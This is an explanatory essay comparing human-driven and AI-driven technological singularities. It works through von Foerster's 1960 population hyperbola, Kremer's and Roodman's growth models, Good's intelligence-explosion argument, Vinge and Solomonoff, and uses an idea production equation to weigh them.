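# Would artificial general intelligence invent differently from humans? Human-driven and AI-driven technological singularities compared

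## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology improves so fast that past experience no longer helps much in predicting the future. There are two main accounts of how one could happen. In the older account, people drive it. A larger population contains more inventors, their inventions let the world support a larger population, and progress speeds up with each round. In the newer account, machines drive it. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an AI system better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing AI systems, so each machine could build a superior successor.

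If more human inventors already make progress faster, it is unclear what machine inventors would add. A company that switches on ten thousand artificial researchers may achieve only what it could have achieved by hiring ten thousand people, apart from saving on salaries. Yet many writers treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a break with everything before it. AGI means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, including research and invention.

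### Three claims inside "different in kind"

People who expect machine inventors to differ in kind from human ones can mean at least three things, which are easily confused.

One claim is about degree. There would be far more inventors, and they would work faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the computing power available to a single leading AI developer today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level at AI research while costing about as much to run as today's systems do, which nobody has yet shown. The paper also estimates that a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that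 much. Both estimates are about the number of researchers, so a large enough human population would produce the same effect.

Another claim, about structure, is that machines close a feedback loop that is open for people, because the output of their research directly increases research effort. When a person invents a better battery, the invention does not produce more inventors, or does so only slowly, by making a society rich enough to feed, educate and pay them. When an AI system finds a way to run AI systems with half the computing power, the same chips can do the work of twice as many artificial researchers almost immediately.

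"Open" is a bit too strong, though. Chan and colleagues point out that earlier technologies had loops too, since better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. They think AI may differ in how much of the work on the next generation the current generation would do. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a technological loop, which runs between fields of research, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. The economic loop doesn't require machine inventors. So the structural claim is best read as being about how strong and how quick the loop is.

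The remaining claim is that machines might find ideas that no number of people could find, however long they worked. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers a related example about Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Standard growth models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If no number of students could match Radford, a future machine might likewise be beyond any number of researchers as good as him. This extension to machines is much shakier than the claim about students. Radford's ideas were within human reach, since he had them, and the example leaves open whether any useful ideas lie beyond that reach.

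Either of these claims could be true without the other. Many machines no smarter than an ordinary researcher could still close the loop if they were cheap enough and good enough at making themselves cheaper. A machine with insights beyond any human's would not close it if nobody set the machine to work on AI research.

### What counts as AGI, and what counts as progress

AGI has no agreed definition. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on this using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable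 Intelligence* (2026) rejects all such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general.

The well-educated adult is a poor benchmark for invention because most well-educated adults have never invented anything. A system could score 100% on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues and still be a mediocre researcher. They seem aware of this gap, because they define a separate category, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development and build markedly more advanced successors without human input. They also note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. The structural claim needs only Recursive AI, since a machine that was superb at AI research and hopeless at chemistry could build better successors without being generally intelligent. The definition of AGI above includes research and invention so that the comparison with human inventors is fair.

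Technological progress means a rise in the technology level, A, which measures how productive current knowledge makes us. Economists who study long-run growth usually use A to mean productivity across the whole economy. Recent models of AI research more often use it to mean the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much work a given stock of chips can do. A forecast about one does not necessarily apply to the other. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) says that a model based on AI efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI work rises sharply but the intelligence behind it need not change.

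### Three senses of "singularity"

"Singularity" is even less clearly defined than "AGI". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, from steadily accelerating change to the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, after which progress slows. Arguments about human and machine inventors mostly use three of them.

- **A mathematical infinity.** In mathematics a quantity has a singularity where it grows without bound as it approaches some finite point. Applied to technology, this would mean infinite progress by a certain date. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find that plausible.
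- **A limit to prediction.** This is the sense in which the writer Vernor Vinge used the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), states the strong version with a chess example: to know where the computer Deep Blue will move, you must play at Deep Blue's level, so nobody can foresee a world run by minds smarter than ours. (A spectator who can't guess a single move can still predict who will win, so the strong version seems to overreach.)
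- **An intelligence explosion.** This is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems. It is Good's idea, and it describes a mechanism, where the other two senses describe a curve and a state of ignorance.

Yudkowsky warns against combining such ideas, because their strong forms contradict each other. For example, someone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that smarter machines will not speed up the trend.

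Definitions also differ within the third sense. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less. A single large jump in speed would qualify, even if progress then continued at a steady new rate. Tadepalli's stricter definition requires the growth rate to keep rising as the technology improves, with no extra chips or human researchers from outside. People now call this a software intelligence explosion, one that comes from better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. Researchers single out software because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips need factories.

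### The idea production equation

One equation, which Ord traces to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, can describe both human-driven and AI-driven progress. In it, the speed of progress depends on the number of inventors and how much they already know. More inventors speed up progress, but doubling their number usually less than doubles the speed, because some of them repeat each other's work. Existing knowledge speeds up progress by supplying tools, but also slows it because the easy discoveries have already been made and can't be made again. Tadepalli's examples of easy discoveries in AI research are deleting duplicated text from training data and striking a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

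In symbols:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which the technology level rises, and L is the number of inventors, human or machine, counted in human-researcher equivalents. The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The duplication parameter λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when inventors are added. Doubling the inventors doubles the speed if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ = 0.5. The difficulty parameter β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

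Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. If the number of inventors is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises. For example, if λ = 0.5 and β = 1 (values chosen for simple arithmetic), the rate halves each time technology doubles, and restoring it takes four times as many inventors. Steady growth therefore requires the number of inventors to keep growing.

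The loop arises when the number of inventors depends on technology. The inventor response, θ (theta), is the percentage by which L rises when A rises by 1%. If chips are fixed and A measures AI efficiency, θ is 1 for artificial researchers, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Putting this response into the equation makes the speed of progress proportional to A^(1 + λθ − β). Better technology speeds up progress through λθ and slows it through β, so the ratio λθ/β measures the strength of the loop. Progress accelerates by itself if the ratio is above 1, and slows if it is below 1 unless more inventors arrive from outside.

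The equation can represent the claim about degree, through L, and the claim about structure, through θ, but not the claim about ideas. Because L is a single total, the equation assumes that inventors differ only in quantity, so enough weak researchers always equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli objects to this equivalence.

### How fast is "explosive"?

Once the number of inventors depends on technology, everything on the right-hand side boils down to a constant and a power of A:

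dA/dt = k × A^p

The exponent p determines the shape of growth. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so growth starts at 10% a year in all three cases.

| Year | p = 0 (linear) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |
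| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | no value |

With p = 0, the technology level A gains the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With p = 1, the percentage growth rate is constant and so is the doubling time, as with money earning a fixed rate of interest. With p = 2, the percentage growth rate rises with A. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit within 10 years. This curve is a hyperbola, the standard case of singular growth. In this equation, any p above 1 makes A infinite at some finite date.

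Super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, does not have to reach infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that the infinity is an artefact of modelling progress with powers of A. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but the measure would still be finite at every date. The same holds if progress is proportional to A × log(A), which could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the research community grew. There is also a physical objection to a true infinity, which would require infinitely many turns of the loop before a fixed date, when each turn, such as building the next AI model, takes time.

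The computer scientist Ed Felten begins his sceptical case in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* by arguing that an infinity is implausible. He adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human population had, with its growth rate rising from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano seems to have the stronger argument on the history. He grants that growth rates can't rise forever, but says most people would call it a singularity if they rose much above today's, even without an infinity.

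Sandberg compares models that contain an infinity with theories of gravity, whose equations also run to infinity in places. Physicists take these infinities as a sign of where the theory stops applying, and they keep using the theory everywhere else. Ord makes the same point about growth, arguing that a hyperbola can describe a long rise well and then fail near the top, when a limit whose effect was too small to notice at the start takes over.

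Sometimes the infinity comes only from the choice of measure. Ord's example is a machine's average time between mistakes, which goes to infinity when the machine becomes perfectly reliable. The machine's percentage of correct answers, however, rises only to 100%.

An infinity in the equations therefore means that the model must break down by the date it gives, not that anything will become infinite. The breakdown can come long before that date. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors published a curve for human population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, the real population has not fitted the curve since 1970.

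## 1960 to 1993: the argument that human population growth leads to a singularity

### The curve and its date

The population curve that reaches infinity in November 2026 first appeared in *Science*, in a five-page article by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They threw out any that seemed to be copies of one another and looked for the smooth curve that passed closest to the rest. They settled on a hyperbola:

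N = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. It therefore doubles each time the remaining time halves. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%.

The exact day is a joke. The fitted date, 2026.87, falls on Friday 13 November, but it had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The paper also runs the curve backwards for fun, reaching a single person, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of the beginning of the universe.

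The table sets the formula's values beside United Nations population estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades after the article came out, the population exceeded the formula's prediction. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that it was still higher than predicted in 1994. The growth rate stopped matching the formula much earlier. The formula implies growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000, while the actual rate peaked at about 2% around 1970 and then fell. Sandberg's remark that the curve stopped fitting in 1970 is therefore right about the growth rate, but the population itself didn't drop below the curve until about 25 years later. For 2020, the formula implies that the population would double in under three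 and a half years, which is biologically impossible.

The predicted date also depends heavily on the data and the curve used. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a more flexible curve to population figures up to 1998 and got 2052, give or take ten years. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, fitted a similar curve to world economic output between the years 1 and 1973. Their curve reached infinity on 23 July 2005.

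### Coalitions, not inventors

Von Foerster and colleagues offered a reason for the shape of the curve. In most species, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for limited food. Von Foerster's group suggested that creatures that can communicate might be an exception, because they can form coalitions until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition copes better with hazards, so growth per head rises with population instead of falling. The group assumed that growth per head was proportional to a power of the population, and their fit gave a power very close to 1.

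This account includes technology, which it calls "adequate technology", but no inventors. The paper observes that people had always managed to develop the technology to feed themselves, or else to produce enough people for their technological tasks. But it inferred this from how well the curve fitted through several technological revolutions, and didn't explain why more people should produce better technology.

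Later retellings tend to supply the missing explanation. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), for example, explains the curve by the feedback loop between population and inventors. The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population has more geniuses in it, but this was in a work separate from von Foerster's, and the economist Michael Kremer did not build a tested model of the loop until 1993. A machine could take an inventor's place in Kremer's loop, but it is unclear what the extra members of von Foerster's coalition contribute, and so what a machine would have to do to join.

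The 1960 article was mainly about population control. It argued that the pessimists of the day were wrong to expect famine, because technology would keep up with population growth. Our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, it said: "They will be squeezed to death." It recommended reducing the average family to just above two children. The press focused on the date, and Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) appeared within weeks.

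### Kremer's derivation

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) derives the same curve by combining Thomas Malthus's claim that technology limits population with Kuznets's claim that population drives technology. The technology level A here means economy-wide productivity, or how much a given number of people can produce from a given amount of land.

Start with output. With the amount of land fixed and set to 1, total output Y depends on technology and on the number of people N:

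Y = A × N^α

The exponent α is between 0 and 1, because each additional person working the same land adds less than the one before. Income per head is therefore A × N^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.

Kremer then adds Malthus's assumption that the population grows when income is above a subsistence level, because more children survive, and shrinks when income is below it. He first assumes that this adjustment is immediate, so income always stays at subsistence. Each level of technology A then supports exactly one population size, which is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). When α is two-thirds, a value Kremer uses, the exponent is 3, so a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people at the same income.

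Then the inventors. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something no matter how many other people there are. An invention also costs the same to make whether ten people or ten million go on to use it, a property economists call non-rivalry. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. This gives

growth rate of A = g × N

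where g is research productivity per person. Since the population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, the last step is a substitution:

growth rate of N = g/(1−α) × N

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a population ten times larger has ten times the growth rate and adds a hundred times as many people each year. The same equation produces von Foerster's hyperbola, but here there is an economic reason for it.

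In the idea production equation, the simple model sets the duplication parameter λ to 1 and the difficulty parameter β to 0, so inventors never repeat one another's work and ideas never get harder to find. Kremer relaxes both of these generous assumptions. The growth rate of population then becomes proportional to N^(λ − β/θ), where the inventor response θ equals 1/(1−α), or 3 in the example. The exponent is positive exactly when the loop strength λθ/β is above 1. If λ is 1 and each invention adds a fixed amount to A rather than a fixed percentage (β = 1), growth still accelerates, but its rate is proportional to N^(2/3) instead of N. Growth could keep accelerating even if ideas got a good deal harder to find, because a Malthusian population responds so strongly to better technology.

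Kremer also estimates the parameters by requiring the equation to match both the long history and the modern world, which he takes to have 2% productivity growth and 1% population growth. He gets λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which imply a loop strength of 6. A λ above 1 is surprising because it means that additional people, on balance, make each other more inventive instead of duplicating work. Kremer mentions that cities and specialisation could have this effect.

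### Growth rates since one million BC

The first test is whether the population grew faster when it was larger. Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years, mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The table shows a selection. Each growth rate is the average from that date to the next one in Kremer's full list, and the last column divides that rate by the population in billions. If the model were exactly right, every number in the last column would be the same.

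| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 9.9% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
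| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The column is very steady from the year 1000 onwards, although the selection leaves out the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War, when growth was zero or negative. It varies widely before the year 1. Kremer suggests that people spreading into empty land may have raised growth in early times, independently of invention.

In his regression over 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, there would have been no such link. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results.

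Kremer has a good argument against one other possible explanation, that technology breeds more technology and that population and its growth rate rose only as a result. For technology alone to produce the historical pattern, its growth rate would have to rise about eightfold every time the technology level doubled. The level roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much.

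### Regions cut off when the ice melted

Kremer's second test is close to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting polar ice raised the sea over the land bridges, and several populations lost contact with each other. If they started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compares them around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

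| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | (used to set g) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | none |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and the people of mainland Australia lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked several mainland technologies, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population,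 the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates, so land area could matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. The model's numerical predictions are also mixed. They are close for Australia and Tasmania, where the model predicts hardly any change over 11,500 years, but the prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. To match the Old World, Kremer needs an effect of population on growth more than six times as strong as the one in his own regression. He calls the assumptions behind the calculation heroic, and shows that starting with more people in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region would raise the American prediction to about 0.2. The order of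 the regions is decent evidence that isolation in small numbers is bad for technology, but it does little to show whether growth is proportional to population.

The isolated regions also raise a problem for the first test. If Tasmanians and Central Asians knew nothing of each other's inventions, it makes little sense to treat everyone on Earth as one pool of inventors. Korotayev and Malkov think this is a large part of why social scientists never took the hyperbolic models seriously. They reply that most people lived in one connected region, and a few thousand Tasmanians don't affect the total. By the end of the first millennium BC this region stretched from the Atlantic to the Pacific, and wheat, the plough, the wheel and iron-working had all spread across it. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, and Kremer's equations allow for inventions that take a long time to spread.

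### How much is known about early populations

A more damaging objection is that nobody knows how many people were alive in ancient times. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's sources and concluded that the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined several archaeological datasets and found that hyperbolic growth fit the best-grounded ones slightly worse than the alternatives did. He is certain that the growth rate rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks the rise could just as well have been a one-off transition as the last stretch of an ancient trend.

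The datasets share sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Angus Maddison's widely used estimates draw heavily on the McEvedy and Jones atlas for everything before 1500. Bradford De Long's million-year series on economic output takes its population figures from Kremer.

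Errors in the population estimates matter a great deal here. On Kremer's figures, the population grew by an average of 0.038% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if there were 255 million people in the year 1 instead of 170 million, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed.

In a reply under Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought this changed little. He argued that growth was obviously far slower in the distant past than it is now, and that it sped up repeatedly after 1500, when the records are decent. Garfinkel's main alternative has three eras, each with its own constant growth rate. Christiano objected that it needs more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and fits the period since 1500 terribly. Cold Takes' *A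 note on historical economic growth*, another reply to Garfinkel, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

Garfinkel seems to be right that the early figures can't support Kremer's proportionality, so the regression depends mostly on the last five hundred years. Christiano is right that growth over those centuries sped up too much to fit a single constant rate. But that acceleration could also come from one slow transition spreading from country to country, which seems hard to distinguish from Kremer's feedback loop using population totals alone.

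### Roodman's random version

Exact proportionality is more than the argument needs anyway, since a growth rate that rises with any positive power of population or output also leads to an infinity. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated that power for gross world product, the total output of the world economy, using figures back to 10,000 BC. Earlier authors had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated the misses as noise. Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built the chance events into the growth process, so that a plague or a lucky invention alters everything that comes after it. Informally, his equation is

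growth rate = s × (output)^B + δ + random shock

where s sets the strength of the feedback and δ covers steady losses and gains such as depreciation. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the feedback part of the growth rate by about 46%.

Because the model is random, enough bad luck could in principle prevent the explosion forever, but starting from output in 2019, the modeled probability of that is about 1 in 10^69. In half of the simulated futures, the explosion happens by 2047. Roodman points out that this conflicts with the laws of physics. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast. In a version of the model where natural resources can be depleted, an explosion can turn into a collapse.

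Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Roodman reports this as a good fit, but if the model were well calibrated, only about a fifth of observations should fall in that range, so the model may assume more randomness than there was in history.

A larger problem is that growth has not sped up recently as this equation predicts. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which should have raised the growth rate markedly, but didn't. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no sign of an explosion, and Roodman lists the stable growth of recent decades among the things his model reproduces poorly. The model is fitted to twelve thousand years of data, but it is a weak guide to the next few decades because it fits the latest and best-measured ones poorly. Roodman replies that steady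 growth is the harder thing to explain. In his equations, constant growth almost never happens if every input to the economy depends on output, and economists usually get it by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate of its own.

### How rising incomes broke the loop

Kremer's own model explains why population growth stopped accelerating. The simple version assumes that population immediately reaches the level that technology can support. When he lets population adjust gradually, the feedback between population and technology eventually ends the acceleration it caused.

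With α at two-thirds, the population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. That is easy while technology improves by a hundredth of a percent a year. But a larger population invents faster, and there is a limit to how fast a population can grow, if only because children take years to grow up. World population growth has never gone much above 2% a year, so once technology improves by more than about 0.7% a year, population growth can't keep up and people get richer.

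At first, higher income means more surviving children, so population growth keeps rising. Past a certain income, further increases slow population growth. Kremer cites several explanations from other economists. When wages rise, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, particularly if women's pay rises relative to men's. Parents also have fewer children when education becomes more important. Demographers call the move from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Worldwide, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman quotes.

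Von Foerster's hyperbola failed because people got richer and chose smaller families, a reason neither camp in 1960 had in mind. It did not fail through famine or people being squeezed to death. In an essay released on the SSC Podcast (2019), Scott Alexander treats the result as a cancelled singularity.

In the loop's terms, the inventor response θ fell. When almost everyone lived at subsistence, a 1% improvement in technology led to about 3% more people. In a rich country, the same improvement doesn't increase the population and may reduce it. Even if Kremer's estimates of λ and β stayed the same, the loop strength would drop from 6 to zero or below. People can be just as inventive, but their inventions no longer lead to more inventors through the birth rate. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this one change can explain both the acceleration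 of the last 10,000 years and the steady growth of the richest countries over the last 150.

The explanation is incomplete. With θ at zero, better technology no longer increases the number of inventors, yet steady progress still requires that number to grow (on Kremer's values, by 1% a year for technological growth of 2%). Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at much the same pace. If progress depends on the number of inventors, something other than the birth rate must have been increasing it.

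## 1965 to 2003: the argument that self-improving machines lead to a singularity

### Good's argument, and the step from one person to a community

The short essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketches a loop in which machines design machines. Such a loop does not depend on the birth rate. Good thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would cost many times more, but reaching the level of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected medicine to "make giant strides every month" from then on. He guessed the date would be 1978.

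The version people usually cite is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
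4. Those machines could do the same, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

The weak point is step 3. Teams design leading computers, so a machine can be better than any one designer and still be worse than all of them working together. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine does the work of a hundred researchers and is added to a community of 10,000. In the idea production equation, it would speed up progress by only 1%, even if nobody's work overlapped, which is too little to count as an explosion.

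*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) distinguishes these levels. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, listed a series of milestones for AI. One was a machine with roughly the problem-solving ability of a single human in its own fields. The next was a machine with the capacity of the whole community of computer scientists, and the last was a machine with many times that capacity. He allowed about ten years between the first two of these milestones and about eleven more to reach the last. Copying makes the first step possible. Training the first machine is expensive, but its memory can be copied directly into other machines, so ten thousand copies cost little more than their hardware.

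In the 1962 essay, Good instead suggested that machines could communicate closely enough to act as a single machine, whereas human committees have to rely on speech. Solomonoff similarly added, as an afterthought, that two scientists share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine can share everything, so making a machine n times bigger should multiply its scientific output by much more than n. That would put the duplication parameter λ above 1 for machines. Neither writer had evidence for this. In a footnote, Good mentioned the opposite possibility, that a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as companies and countries can, though he leaned against it.

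Copying seems the safer of the two premises. With copying, the intelligence explosion depends more on the price of hardware than on how intelligent the first machine is, and much of Good's argument becomes a claim about the number of inventors.

The gap is easy to miss when the argument is written as an equation. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020), human engineers of fixed intelligence improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it is as intelligent as they are. AI then takes over as the engineer, and growth becomes hyperbolic. If processor performance doubles every 18 months before the handover, it reaches infinity about 2.2 years afterward. But the handover comes when one supercomputer matches one human brain, and one artificial engineer would not replace the whole industry of engineers that kept up the 18-month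 doubling.

Step 4 also has a gap, because each machine could improve on the last by a smaller and smaller margin. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this in a 2010 reconstruction of the argument. If the first improvement were 10% and each later one were half the one before, no machine would be more than 22% better than the first. Good wrote in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not. If it did, he wrote, the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women.

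### Vinge on speed and prediction

Good argued that each machine would be better than its predecessor. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added that each would also arrive sooner. Once intelligence greater than ours drives progress, he argued, progress will include the creation of still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to evolution. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because every variation has to be tested in the real world. People can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected much faster simulations on computers to be a step of similar size.

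Vinge also claimed that the singularity would make prediction impossible, calling it a point "where our models must be discarded". He said science fiction writers had noticed this first. They used to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but when they extrapolated carefully, they now found they could not see past a point in the near future.

These two claims depend on different kinds of machine. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman" and a mind that is better in some deeper way "strongly superhuman". He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The claim about speed needs only a weakly superhuman mind, but the claim about prediction seems to need a strongly superhuman one, because a forecaster can say something about fast human-like researchers by imagining many ordinary ones. Solomonoff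 had done this when he reasoned that a scientific community a hundred times larger could give the world relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year. People can imagine such a year, though they would struggle to absorb all the changes.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence of any kind could bring about the singularity. He listed four possible routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

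He also described how it might fail. Brains could be far more powerful than most researchers believed, perhaps ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day. Designing better hardware would then become too complex for people, and nobody would be able to automate the work, so hardware progress would level off. In terms of the idea production equation, ideas would get harder to find and there would be no machine inventors to compensate.

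### Computers that speed up their own improvement

Neither Good nor Vinge calculated how fast the loop would run. Solomonoff did, eight years before Vinge's essay. The simplest version of his model is one that Ord gives. Here A is the speed of computers, which had been doubling regularly for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. Suppose machine researchers, running on those computers, take over the work of keeping the trend going, and their first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year:

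2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and computing speed becomes infinite.

The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes. Each doubling stands for a new generation of computers that somebody has to design, manufacture and install, but the calculation includes only the time spent thinking.

Solomonoff's own model was slower and more detailed. The cost of computing halves every four years while the research community stays the same size, and every two years once there are as many machine researchers as human ones. He wrote this as two equations:

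dc/dt = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and machine together, with the human part set to 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which starts at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, and at starting prices R = 1 buys enough of them in a year to equal the whole human community.

Kremer later used the second equation for people, in 1993, assuming no duplicated work and no increase in difficulty (λ = 1 and β = 0). In Kremer's model, better technology produces more inventors by feeding more people, while in Solomonoff's it does so by letting each dollar buy more machine researchers.

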